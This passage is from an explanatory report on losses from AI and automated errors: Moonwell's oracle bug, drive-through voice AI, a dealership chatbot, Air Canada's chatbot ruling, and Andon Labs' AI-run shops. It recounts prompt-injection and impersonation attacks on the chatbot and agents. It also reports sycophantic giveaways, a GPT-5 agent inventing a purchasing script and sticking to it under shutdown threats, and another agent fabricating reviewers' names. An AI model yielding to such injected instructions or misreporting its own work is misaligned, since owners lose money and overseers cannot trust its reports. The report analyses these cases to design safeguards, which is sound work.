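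Moonwell accepted tokens including cbETH, which Coinbase issues and backs with ether. In February 2026 one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. To get cbETH's price in dollars, the oracle had to multiply 1.12 by the dollar price of ether, then a little under $2,000.

On 15 February Moonwell activated MIP-X43, which moved its main markets to new price contracts. Moonwell explained that the new configuration for cbETH left out the multiplication, as reported in Catenaa's *Moonwell Oracle Error Triggers $1.8M Bad Debt* (2026). The oracle gave the price as $1.12 instead of about $2,200.

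Loans backed by cbETH now appeared to have almost no collateral behind them. Bots could repay about a dollar of debt and receive a whole cbETH, according to CoinDesk's *Moonwell's $1.12 nightmare* (2026). They took 1,096 cbETH, worth about $2.4 million, for little more than $1,000. Borrowers who had lost their collateral had little reason to repay the rest of their loans, which helped leave Moonwell with about $1.78 million of bad debt (loans it could not expect to recover).

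Many of the borrowers also lost money. According to a summary of Moonwell's recovery plan posted on the crypto exchange MEXC, about 181 borrowers lost a net total of $2.68 million. This figure measures a different loss from the bad debt, so the two should not simply be added together. Moonwell proposed to pay the borrowers about $310,000 immediately and the remaining $2.37 million from future income over 12 months.

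A crude check could have prevented the loss. The new price was 99.95% below the old one, so a rule against activating any price contract whose first price differed from the current one by more than half would have blocked the change. Unlike Quoine, Moonwell had a correct price to compare with until the switch.

### What part AI played

Rekt's *Moonwell* (2026), an article on a site that covers crypto losses, traced the fault to a commit (a saved code change) that listed Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* went further and called the oracle "vibe-coded" in its headline, a term for code that people accept from an AI model without examining it closely. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) also went further, attributing the loss to AI-generated code in its title. It is an entry in the organisation's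 AI incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's contents as its official view.

The evidence shows only that an AI model took part in writing the code. A co-author line does not show which parts of the code the model wrote, or whether a person or the model left out the multiplication. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* describes the code more carefully, as "at least partially developed by an AI tool".

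Moonwell's history is another reason not to blame the AI model too much. Protos describes two pricing losses from before Claude Opus 4.6 contributed to this commit, and connects neither with AI-written code. In October 2025, a gap between two price sources during a market crash led to $1.7 million of bad debt. The following month, a hack of another crypto service distorted one of Moonwell's prices and led to a further $3.7 million. A check on sudden price changes would be useful whoever writes the code.

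CoinDesk describes the faulty change as governance-approved, which means that holders of Moonwell's tokens had voted for it. It is much less clear how carefully anyone read the code first. Rekt suggests that people approved code they did not understand, but only poses this as a question.

A vote is a poor way to catch a missing multiplication. The voters had to decide whether they wanted the new price contracts, and those who did had little reason to redo the arithmetic. They would have been more likely to catch the error if the proposal had included a preview showing that cbETH would be priced at $1.12. Approval gates for AI agents have the same weakness when they show the reviewer a command but not its result.

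### The approval rule that delayed the repair

According to Rekt, the error was discovered about four minutes after the change took effect. Moonwell's risk manager cut the borrow cap, the limit on how much cbETH users could borrow. This was sensible because the false price also made cbETH far too cheap to borrow, but the cut did not correct the price or stop the liquidations.

To correct the price, Moonwell had to change the oracle again. That required another vote and then a timelock, a compulsory wait before an approved change takes effect, which together took five days. In the exposure formula, the time to notice was about four minutes, and the time to halt could have been 1,800 times as long.

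Delaying changes gives users time to withdraw their money if they dislike what is coming, and it hinders an attacker who has gained control of the votes. Moonwell's mistake was having no faster way to suspend a change that had already gone wrong, so the same approval process that let the error through also delayed its correction.

It is unclear how much money the delay cost. Rekt also reports that the bots had taken all 1,096 cbETH by the time the risk manager cut the cap, which would mean most of the damage happened quickly. MEXC dates the liquidations covered by the recovery plan from 14 to 18 February, which suggests some continued for days, although 14 February is before the faulty price took effect. If the bots did most of the damage in the first few minutes, even a good emergency procedure would have saved little, and Moonwell needed the automatic price check much more.

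Still, it makes sense to require less approval for stopping a system than for starting or changing it, because a pause does less than new code and so needs less checking. Moonwell could have let its risk manager pause cbETH liquidations for, say, 24 hours, and still required a vote for the corrected code. Knight's staff made things worse by changing software in a hurry, which is a reason to keep the power to pause separate from the power to change code.

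The power to pause liquidations also carries risks. If cbETH's price had really been falling, a pause would have increased the bad debt. A dishonest manager could also use a pause to protect a friend's loan. Moonwell could reduce these risks by making each pause expire automatically and requiring a vote to extend it. The same arrangement would suit an AI agent that buys supplies. The owner might require a manager's approval for large orders, but anyone in the office should be able to suspend the agent, and only the manager should be able to restart it.

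A platform also has to reverse a transaction quickly, before the recipient passes on the money or goods. Quoine acted within a day, but it had promised its customers that it would not reverse trades. At Moonwell, compensating the borrowers was to take a year, and at least part of the recovery package needed another vote, as The Cryptonomist (2026) reported. A platform can avoid both problems by deciding beforehand who may reverse a transaction, how far from the market price it must be, and by what deadline. It could also hold the proceeds of any trade far from the market price for a few hours, so that someone has time to check the trade before the money is moved.

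## Chatbots that accepted 18,000 cups of water and a one-dollar car

Programs had already moved the money at Quoine and Moonwell by the time people argued over the trades. Two of the best-known chatbot mistakes didn't get that far. In August 2025, news outlets reported that a customer had ordered 18,000 cups of water from the AI system at a Taco Bell drive-through in the US. In December 2023, a Californian car dealer's chatbot agreed to sell a new SUV for one dollar. The dealer didn't sell the car, and the water order seems never to have been filled. Air Canada did lose money over a more ordinary chatbot error, about refunds.

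### The 18,000 cups of water

Taco Bell's system talks to customers through the menu-board speaker, works out which items they want and enters the order. Many retellings suggest that it accepted an order for 18,000 cups of water or broke down over it. The BBC's *Taco Bell rethinks AI drive-through after man orders 18,000 waters* reported that the customer "seemingly crashed the system". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1274* says that the AI reportedly stalled and that staff had to intervene.

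Taco Bell's system probably did not accept the water order. According to International Business Times UK's *Taco Bell is Using AI to Take Your Order at Drive-thru's*, the video is a short YouTube clip titled "How to Bypass AI", in which a customer calmly asks for 18,000 water cups and the system connects him to an employee almost at once. BroBible's *Taco Bell Reconsidering A.I. In Drive-Thrus After Backlash And Viral Pranks* also describes the attempt to place the order as unsuccessful.

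Ha (2025), in *Taco Bell is having second thoughts about relying on AI*, explained that the customer wanted to deal with a person. Other customers used the same trick. The Daily Dot's *1,000 waters* describes a clip in which a man asks for a thousand waters, the AI replies "Let me get a team member to help you", and he then orders normally from the employee. Upworthy's *Man shares simple 3-word hack to skip Taco Bell's AI* cites a YouGov survey in which 55% of Americans said they would rather order from a person at a drive-through, and 4% chose an AI chatbot.

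None of these reports mentions a charge or any water being served. Even if the order had reached the kitchen, the restaurant would have lost some cups and time only if an employee had started filling 18,000 cups without questioning the order.

It is unclear why the system handed the customer over. The ordering software may have had a hard limit on quantity, or the AI model may have flagged the request as unusual. The two would look the same in a video, but only a hard limit would still block the order if the customer convincingly claimed to need the water for a marathon.

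### Taco Bell's response

Dane Mathews, Taco Bell's chief digital and technology officer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that August that the voice AI sometimes let him down and sometimes really surprised him. By then the company had it in more than 500 drive-throughs and said the system had processed two million orders. Mathews called its future use a "very active conversation" with franchisees, and suggested that restaurants with long queues might do better with a person taking orders. Taco Bell would coach restaurants on when to use the AI and when to monitor it and step in.

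It makes sense for the AI to take fewer orders at busy times. Monitoring is a weaker safeguard, because the employee who is supposed to listen for errors is probably also packing food. Knight Capital's staff had a much bigger reason to pay attention but still did not read 97 warning emails.

Taco Bell expanded its use of voice AI, although headlines about a "rethink" had suggested it might give up on the technology. In July 2026, Taco Bell and its supplier Omilia announced that Omilia's system had reached more than 890 US restaurants in 38 states (Ellichipuram, 2026, *Taco Bell expands use of Omilia voice AI in US drive-throughs*). Taco Bell also works with other suppliers. Restaurant Dive links the trouble in 2025 to a system that Taco Bell's parent company, Yum, built with Nvidia, while the AI Incident Database lists Omilia as the alleged developer, so it is hard to say whether the expansion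 involves the software in the video.

### McDonald's and the unwanted nuggets

McDonald's had already tried a similar system with IBM, starting in 2021. Fortune (2023) reported that customers had received items they didn't want, including nine sweet teas and four sides of ketchup. The BBC reported that the system added bacon to one customer's ice cream and hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets to another customer's order.

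McDonald's announced the end of the trial in June 2024 and removed the technology from more than 100 restaurants, according to PYMNTS's *Taco Bell Finds Voice AI Still Needs a Human Touch*. The BBC attributes the withdrawal to misunderstood orders. McDonald's said only that it had made the decision "after thoughtful review" and still saw an opportunity in voice ordering. It later began working on the idea with Google Cloud, and Restaurant Dive reported in July 2026 that McDonald's plans included automated ordering again.

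The McDonald's mistakes are more worrying than the 18,000 cups because these customers were trying to order normally. They also call for different checks. A limit on the total price would catch hundreds of dollars' worth of nuggets but not bacon on ice cream, which the ordering software could block with a list of the extras allowed on each item.

### How often employees step in

The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion shows the drive-thru has entered a new phase*, an article about the 2026 expansion, compares how often employees had to help the AI at three chains. The rate was 30% at Taco Bell and 33% at Wendy's, but only 3% at Bojangles, a fried-chicken chain. The article cites this as evidence that Bojangles's supplier, Hi Auto, has the more mature technology.

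The figures come from Intouch Insight's *Emerging Experiences* (2025). Intouch Insight sells mystery shopping, in which paid testers pose as customers, and it released the study in partnership with the trade publication *QSR Magazine*. The study names no outside sponsor and does not say who paid for the visits. Intouch has its own commercial interest, since it sells restaurants the kind of monitoring that the study recommends, but this gives it no obvious reason to favour Hi Auto. The Next Web's article is more one-sided, because it leaves out the results for order accuracy:

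| Chain, January 2025 | Employee stepped in | Order was accurate | Shopper found the AI "easy and smooth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bojangles | 3% | 78% | 67% |
| Taco Bell | 30% | 93% | 57% |
| Wendy's | 33% | 80% | 23% |

Bojangles had the fewest interventions and also the least accurate orders. Taco Bell did slightly better than the 89% accuracy that employees without AI had achieved in Intouch's 2024 study, and Bojangles did much worse. An employee who steps in may be preventing a mistake, and a chain could reduce its intervention rate to zero by telling staff never to help.

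The samples are also small: Intouch made 40 visits to each chain, so the percentages correspond to one intervention at Bojangles, 12 at Taco Bell and 13 at Wendy's. If the visits were representative, the true intervention rate could plausibly be as high as 13% at Bojangles and anywhere from about 17% to 47% at Taco Bell. The gap between Bojangles and Taco Bell is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

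Another set of 120 visits gives some evidence that interventions help. In Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025), employees took over about 21% of the AI's orders that summer, most often because the AI couldn't handle a special request, a question or an unavailable item. Those orders were accurate 95% of the time, compared with 81% when the AI worked alone. Employees took over only about 25 orders, so chance may explain part of the difference. But those were probably the harder orders, which would make the employees' result more impressive.

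The 30% figure is now old, dating from before the video of the 18,000 cups became news. For Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), shoppers visited Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's in June and July 2026. The AI took at least part of 92 orders and completed 77 of them. A person presumably finished the other 15, or 16%. Accuracy at the AI locations was 90.8%, about the same as the 89.3% in Intouch's main survey of 13 chains. These figures combine three chains, so they don't give a new rate for Taco Bell, but they suggest the AI now makes about as many mistakes as people do.

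The remaining mistakes are mostly small, and customers sometimes pay for them. One shopper in 2026 wanted chili instead of fries with a combo meal, but received and paid for both. No sensible quantity limit would catch this error. The customer has to, so the restaurant needs to show or read back the order before taking payment. Across all the drive-throughs in the main survey, 85.3% of visits included some such confirmation.

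### How a customer rewrote the dealer's instructions

Chevrolet of Watsonville, a dealership in California, had a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions. Fullpath supplied it, using OpenAI's ChatGPT. In December 2023 a visitor named Chris Bakke gave the chatbot new instructions, which GM Authority's *GM Dealer Chat Bot Agrees To Sell 2024 Chevy Tahoe For $1* (2023) reproduces. He told it to agree with anything the customer said, however ridiculous, and to end every response by calling it a legally binding offer, with "no takesies backsies".

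Bakke then wrote that he needed a 2024 Chevy Tahoe, a large SUV that costs more than $50,000 new, and that his maximum budget was one dollar. The chatbot called it a deal and added the sentence he had dictated.

This technique is called prompt injection. The model behind a chatbot receives the business's instructions and the customer's messages as one piece of text. The business's instructions come first and usually explain what the chatbot is for and which subjects it should stick to. Developers train models to give these instructions more weight, but nothing enforces any instruction in a prompt. If a customer's message is phrased like an instruction, the model may follow it.

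The Decoder reported that another visitor, Colin Fraser, pretended to be a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to offer. The chatbot cut the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and eventually added a weekend at a luxury resort. The dealership apparently responded with a new guardrail, but another user got around it by posing as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Fullpath then shut the chatbot down.

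Landymore reports in *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1* that Fullpath's chief executive, Aharon Horowitz, defended the chatbot by saying that most people who tried to trick it had failed, some after hours of trying. This is some evidence that the instructions worked, but trying is free and only one attempt has to succeed. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 300 attempts would succeed.

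Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* describes trying to get a similar deal from a Ford dealer in Michigan that also used Fullpath's technology. The chatbot refused to sell a new Bronco for a dollar. It then offered a used one that might fit the budget, but apologised when the testers accepted, because the dealer had no used Broncos at that price. The chatbot could handle a silly request, but the testers deliberately didn't use Bakke's trick, so the test provides little evidence about whether it could resist prompt injection.

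### Was the dollar deal legally binding?

Landymore wrote that the offer was not binding but gave no legal reasoning. Nobody seems to have asked a court to decide, but the dealer would almost certainly have won.

A contract needs an offer and an acceptance. Bakke arguably made an offer when he proposed a dollar, and the chatbot's "deal" looks like an acceptance. The low price isn't a problem in itself, because courts don't usually ask whether a price is fair, but they do ask how a reasonable person in the customer's position would have understood the reply. Bakke had told the chatbot to agree to everything and had written the words "legally binding" himself, so he could hardly have taken those words as the dealer's decision. In *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), a US federal court rejected a man's claim to a fighter jet that Pepsi had jokingly offered in a television advertisement, because no reasonable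 person would have thought the offer was serious.

The dealer could also have argued mistake. California's Supreme Court considered a much more plausible pricing error in *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), when a newspaper advertised a dealer's used Jaguar for $25,995 instead of $37,995. The court held that the advertisement was an offer and that the buyer had accepted it. But it let the Jaguar dealer out of the contract, because the mistake was honest and a 32% loss was severe enough to make enforcement unfair. The Jaguar dealer didn't have to prove that the buyer knew about the mistake. A judge might see a chatbot differently from a misprint, since the dealer chose to let software write unscripted replies, but a 99.99% loss would be a strong argument for releasing the dealer from the contract.

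The chatbot's authority to make a deal also matters. A business is normally bound by what an employee agrees to if it gave the employee the power to agree to it, or led the customer to believe it had done so. A chatbot isn't an employee, but a court could still ask what the dealer had led customers to expect. Watsonville offered the chatbot as a way to get answers to questions. Car buyers are used to salespeople who have to check a price with the manager, and Fraser evidently thought the chatbot would need a manager's permission too.

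The result would be the same if California had adopted UNCITRAL's model law with the optional Article 8, because Bakke plainly knew the dealer did not expect its chatbot to sell a Tahoe for a dollar.

Fraser's discount is a harder case because $17,300 is only 7% below the original price, and a customer could easily believe that a dealer would agree to it. Fraser would have had a weak claim because he got the price by impersonating a manager. But if the chatbot had offered an honest customer the same discount unprompted, the dealer would have had trouble calling it an obvious mistake.

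### Why Air Canada had to pay

In the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an honest customer relied on a chatbot's believable answer. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline did not actually accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets, took the flights and applied, and Air Canada refused.

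Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. The chatbot's message had linked to the correct policy, but the tribunal did not think Moffatt should have had to check one part of the website against another.

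The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had a duty to Moffatt to take reasonable care that its information was accurate. It failed to do so, and he lost money by reasonably relying on what it told him. The tribunal did not have to find that the chatbot had made a contract. Bakke could not have used this argument, because he didn't believe the chatbot and lost nothing.

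The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small, but it is a better guide than the Tahoe incident to what businesses should worry about. A chatbot's statement is most likely to cost money when it is wrong but believable and the customer acts on it before anyone corrects it.

### Limits in the ordering system

The Watsonville chatbot could write that it had sold a car, but it had no tool for selling one. An employee still had to prepare the paperwork, take the payment and hand over the keys. Employees already do this work for every sale, so the dealer had a human approval step at almost no extra cost. This arrangement is probably a good starting point for a small business that wants a chatbot.

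A drive-through can't work the same way, because the AI is there to enter orders without an employee. Instead, the restaurant can set its ordering software to send an order to an employee if, for example, it contains more than 20 of one item or comes to more than $150. These limits have to apply to the running total, since an AI stuck in a loop could add ten nuggets at a time, much as Knight's router sent small child orders. They would catch the water and the expensive nuggets whatever the customer said to the model. A customer who really wanted 30 tacos would have to wait for an employee to confirm the order.

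A dealer that let its chatbot complete sales would need a price floor. The sales software could look up the car's list price and reject any offer more than, say, 5% below it. Giving the chatbot no control over the price would be safer still. The chatbot would send only the car's stock number, and the software would fill in the price from the dealer's records. Prompt injection could still make the chatbot pick the wrong car, but it couldn't lower that car's price.

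A 5% floor would have blocked Fraser's discount on the Trax too. But if the dealer let its salespeople take 10% off and set the floor to match, the discount would have gone through. Price floors stop absurd prices, which courts are unlikely to enforce anyway, but they are less useful against believable ones, where the legal risk is greater. For believable discounts, a manager's approval is worth the wait, especially on a purchase as large as a car.

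None of these limits controls what a chatbot tells people. Air Canada's chatbot couldn't pay refunds itself, since customers had to apply to the airline for them, but the airline still lost its case. When customers ask about refunds or other policies, showing the published rule word for word would be safer than letting the model paraphrase it. A dealer could also state next to the chat window that only a signed order fixes the price. That would make it harder for a customer to claim that the chatbot had authority to agree to a discount, but it wouldn't stop the chatbot from making unauthorized promises, such as a weekend at a resort.

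## Shops run by AI agents: sales below cost and repeated over-ordering

Since 2025 a start-up called Andon Labs has been letting AI agents choose stock, set prices and deal with customers and suppliers. So far the agents have mostly lost money. Those that ran office vending machines sold things below cost, usually because customers talked them into it. In 2026 the agents running a San Francisco shop and a Stockholm café bought things nobody needed, without anyone tricking them into it.

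### How Project Vend worked

Andon Labs, which tests AI models for safety, opened its first real shop in 2025 as part of Project Vend, a joint experiment with Anthropic. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the business under the nickname Claudius.

Anthropic gave Claudius web search, a place to keep notes and control of the checkout prices. Claudius also had an email tool for ordering from wholesalers, but the tool couldn't send real emails. Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and its staff restocked the fridge. The customers were Anthropic employees, who talked to Claudius on Slack.

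Claudius could change prices by itself, but people had to do the buying. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the company deliberately kept this arrangement in the second phase by giving Claudius no access to a payment system, so it always had to check with a human before a purchase. This protected the experiment's bank account but did little for the shop's profits. Anthropic wanted to find out how Claudius would run a business, so the people doing the buying presumably had little reason to overrule it.

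### Tungsten cubes and staff discounts

An employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Other employees wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius started taking orders. It quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, so it sold some for less than it had paid. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes that it later sold at a loss.

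Claudius also gave discount codes to people who asked on Slack, and let others use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. One employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff because they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced a plan to get rid of discount codes, but offered them again within days.

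Anthropic suspected that Claudius gave in so easily because its developers had trained the model to be a helpful assistant. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claudius also passed up an easy profit. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. Claudius did refuse requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances.

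A price floor in the checkout software would have prevented many of these losses. The software would need a record of what each item had cost so it could reject any discount that took the price lower. But Claudius could agree on a price for a cube before the shop had bought it. In that case, the software would also have to block the purchase if the supplier charged more than the customer had agreed to pay.

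### The Happy Hour

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven AI-run vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Its *Safety Report* (2025) puts their total sales at just over $14,000, from more than 500 users. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in to help.

During a "Happy Hour", an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 sold everything for $1, including special orders of expensive goods. When one customer saw nothing in stock that he wanted and asked to buy credit for later, the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.

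A second customer, whom Andon Labs calls Ben, asked for a thousand of those credits for $1,000. The agent at first took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000. Ben told it to do the maths correctly, and it agreed to give him $50,000 of credit. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. This left Ben with $49,000 of credit for nothing, which fell to $48,987 after the agent deducted $13 for his Happy Hour orders.

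Andon Labs describes this as effectively a direct loss of $49,000. The actual loss may be smaller, because credit costs a shop nothing until somebody redeems it, and the machines sold mostly small items. It may also be larger, because the agent was letting Ben spend his credit at Happy Hour prices. At a dollar each, he could have claimed nearly 49,000 items, whatever they cost the shop.

Those items included cars. When another customer asked whether a Tesla Cybertruck was on the menu, the agent added one to his order for $1, along with three tungsten cubes for $3.

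Eventually someone asked the agent whether the Happy Hour made financial sense. The agent sent Andon Labs an urgent alert, estimating that the goods would cost about $493,345 and bring in $40, and asked whether it should revise some of the orders. It then cancelled orders from the Happy Hour. Andon Labs doesn't say whether the agent cancelled all of them, or what happened to Ben's credit.

The $493,345 is the agent's own figure, and Andon Labs did not publish a breakdown. A new Cybertruck cost about $70,000 or more at the time, so a handful of them would explain most of it. As with the one-dollar Tahoe, the loss was stated but never happened, because the agent had only about $1,001 in its account and could not buy anything without a person's help.

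Even the $1,001 is doubtful. The alert counted Ben's $1,000 as a major cash injection, although the agent had let him pay with credit. Unless Ben paid in cash after all, the agent reported money to its owner that had never arrived.

A price floor based on recorded costs would have blocked the sale of the dollar cubes. The shop would have had no recorded cost for a Cybertruck, so the software would also need to refuse to sell any item without one. To prevent purchases like Ben's, the shop would need a separate rule that credit is sold only at face value.

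The customers were trying to cause trouble. Andon Labs says that people at most of its sites try to fool the agents several times a day. It welcomes the free safety testing but accepts that this makes the shops less realistic. Ordinary customers would probably have cost the shop less, but any shop on the internet will attract some people who try the same tricks for money and may not give the goods back.

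### The purchasing tool that did not exist

Andon Labs has kept some of these tricks from losing money by having people make the final purchases. Some users copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile. The agent could see only the name, so it believed them and agreed to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but a person had to place the order and nobody did. Human review also stopped an agent's email to MIT asking about licensing new algorithms for a customer who claimed to have a $1 million budget.

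Another agent, running on GPT-5, gave Andon Labs a largely made-up description of its purchasing process. It said it used a script that logged in to Amazon, filled the cart and stopped at the last page, where a human had to click the button to place the order.

Andon Labs had not given the agent any such script, although what the agent described sounds like a well-designed approval gate. When an Andon Labs employee told the agent this, it replied that the script ran on a server he couldn't see, and gave a name for the script and a list of its inputs. When the employee threatened to shut it down, the agent offered to stop preparing carts but never admitted that it hadn't been preparing any.

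A person did place the orders, so the invention did no direct harm, but an owner with no approval step could have received the same reassuring answer. Another of Andon Labs' agents, running on the smaller model gpt-oss-20b, claimed that at least two members of a pricing team reviewed every price change, and it made up four names when asked who they were.

An owner should therefore test an approval gate rather than rely on the agent's description of it. The simplest test is to tell the agent to place a small order and then withhold approval. If the supplier still receives the order, the gate doesn't work. It also helps to know which logins can use the payment card. Andon Labs knew which tools its agent had because it built the system, but a shopkeeper who rents an agent from a software company probably won't know this.

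Requiring human approval can also cause trouble when nobody is available to give it. Andon Labs handles refunds by hand, and at one point its staff did not respond for at least half an hour while customers were asking for their money. An agent acting as chief executive had no means of paying the refunds, so it only filled its records with useless tasks and notes about a "nuclear payment apocalypse". An agent with wider access might have found some other way to pay. It would be safer for the software to tell customers that their refunds are pending, and not to call the model about the refunds again until a person has answered.

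### An AI manager as the approver

For the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic moved to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash, who set sales targets and was supposed to stop the discounts. Seymour told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Seymour's approval and that every sale needed a margin of at least 50%, which meant charging at least twice what the item had cost.

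After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, or more than 800.

That works out at one refusal in nine, but most of the requests might have been reasonable. The refunds are better evidence that Seymour was a careless reviewer. While discounts fell, Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, and the shop gave up all the revenue from those sales. Anthropic thinks the business may have started making money despite its chief executive.

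The margin rule was also just a message from one model to another, so nothing enforced it. Even an enforced minimum price would not have accounted for refunds. If a cube cost $40, the rule would require a price of at least $80, but a $50 refund would leave the shop with $30. A useful price floor has to apply to what the shop keeps after discounts, refunds and credits.

Required price checks seem to have helped more. When a customer asked for a new product, Anthropic had Claudius look up the price and delivery time before replying. Claudius then began quoting higher, more realistic prices and longer, more realistic waits. It could also now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment from customers before ordering. Anthropic counts these procedures among its most effective changes.

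Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, but it is hard to be sure how much the price checks contributed. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and by then the staff had also begun to tire of haggling.

Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try both versions of the set-up. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. The improved figures from Anthropic's own offices may therefore be a better guide to how the agent handles ordinary customers than to how it handles determined ones.

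### Why a reviewer may share the agent's errors

Anthropic noticed that Seymour had many of Claudius's blind spots, and thought this made sense because both ran on the same underlying model. The effect on an approval gate can be large. The chance that a bad decision gets through is:

chance that the agent makes a bad decision × chance that the reviewer approves it, given that it is bad

The second number is easy to get wrong, because tests may use a random mix of bad deals instead of the kind that this agent proposes. Suppose an agent proposes 100 bad deals, and tests suggest that the reviewer misses 10% of bad deals. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, ten get through. But suppose half of the agent's bad deals come from a weakness that the reviewer shares, such as giving in to a friendly customer, and the reviewer misses 90% of those. It then approves 45 deals from that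 half and five from the other, so 50 get through.

Two models can miss the same legal problem. A product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Seymour enthusiastically drafted terms for 400 pounds. The Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans this kind of contract. Neither model mentioned the law, and they were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about it.

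A reviewer also needs to know whether the agent's information is true. Andon Labs uses AI models to monitor its vending agents for misbehaviour in real time, but to save money it shows them only a short stretch of messages at a time. It admits that these monitors often can't tell whether an agent is telling the truth. Without access to the payment records, a reviewer that sees "the customer has already paid" can only take the agent's word for it.

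Choosing a reviewer from another company might help with gaps in knowledge. It would probably help less with eagerness to please, since Andon Labs had used six different models by August 2025 and described all its agents as very sycophantic. (Automated reviewers of coding agents can have similar problems.)

Ordinary software is often better than a second model at reviewing prices. A program that compares the price with the recorded cost gives the same result however friendly the customer is. It can't recognise an illegal onion contract, but it can send any unfamiliar type of deal to a person, and these should be rare for a snack vending machine.

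### Candles, eggs and napkins

In 2026 Andon Labs gave its agents larger businesses to run. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month for Andon Market, a store in San Francisco, and put $100,000 in a bank account. It gave a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told Luna to make a profit. The founders told Observer that they wanted to learn what such an agent can and can't handle, and that they weren't chasing retail profits (*Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026).

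The shop opened on 10 April, and Luna, the AI agent running it, kept ordering candles, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Bloomberg also reported the excess orders in *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them as merchandise.

It is unclear whether anyone at Andon Labs reviewed these orders before they were placed. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post under its own name, the agent Luna claimed that no human had approved its orders for items such as tinned seafood and greeting cards. That claim is weak evidence, given GPT-5's imaginary Amazon script. An SFGate reporter, quoted by Slashdot, wrote that humans had to rubber-stamp every decision. If humans did approve the candle orders, their review cannot have been very strict.

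Mona, the AI agent at Andon Café in Stockholm, ran on Google's Gemini. The café opened in mid-April, and Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week of stocking it, although the kitchen had no stove. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of what followed. Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

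The order for 120 eggs was worse than the one for 6,000 napkins. Napkins keep, and 6,000 would last two months if 100 customers a day took one each. The eggs were a waste from the start, but a spending cap or quantity limit would almost certainly have allowed the order, because 120 eggs is a normal quantity for a café and the price was normal too.

The baristas saw the problem because they knew the kitchen. If one of them had spent a few minutes checking each week's order before Mona sent it, they would probably have caught the eggs and the tomatoes. Owners could also give the agent a list of the café's equipment, but someone would have to think of everything that matters in advance, whereas a barista can notice an order for eggs without having predicted it.

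### Orders that drop out of memory

*An AI Agent Runs This Experimental Swedish Café* reports that Andon Labs blames Mona's repeat orders on the agent's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A shop produces far more text than this over several weeks, so software has to drop or shorten older messages. If the record of an order is no longer in the window, the model has to look it up to take the order into account. Anthropic had given Claudius a note-taking tool for the same reason.

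The mistake is easy to see in the sum that any shop does before ordering:

amount to order = target stock − stock on the shelf − stock already on order

Suppose a café wants 1,000 paper cups, has 200, and ordered 800 yesterday, so it should order none today. An agent with no record of yesterday's order will buy another 800. If delivery takes two days and the agent checks stock five times a day, it can place ten orders before the first box arrives.

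Mona placed ten orders with one supplier of disposable goods in 48 hours. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, this wasted $106 in delivery fees alone. Some of the orders may not have been duplicates but orders for different items that a person would have bought together.

Simple software would help in either case. It could keep a list of open orders outside the model and subtract them from the agent's new requests. It could also hold those requests and send each supplier one combined order a day, which would have turned ten deliveries into two or three. Knight Capital's router needed a similar check. Mona's orders also went out slowly enough for a person to notice, but nobody seems to have been counting them.

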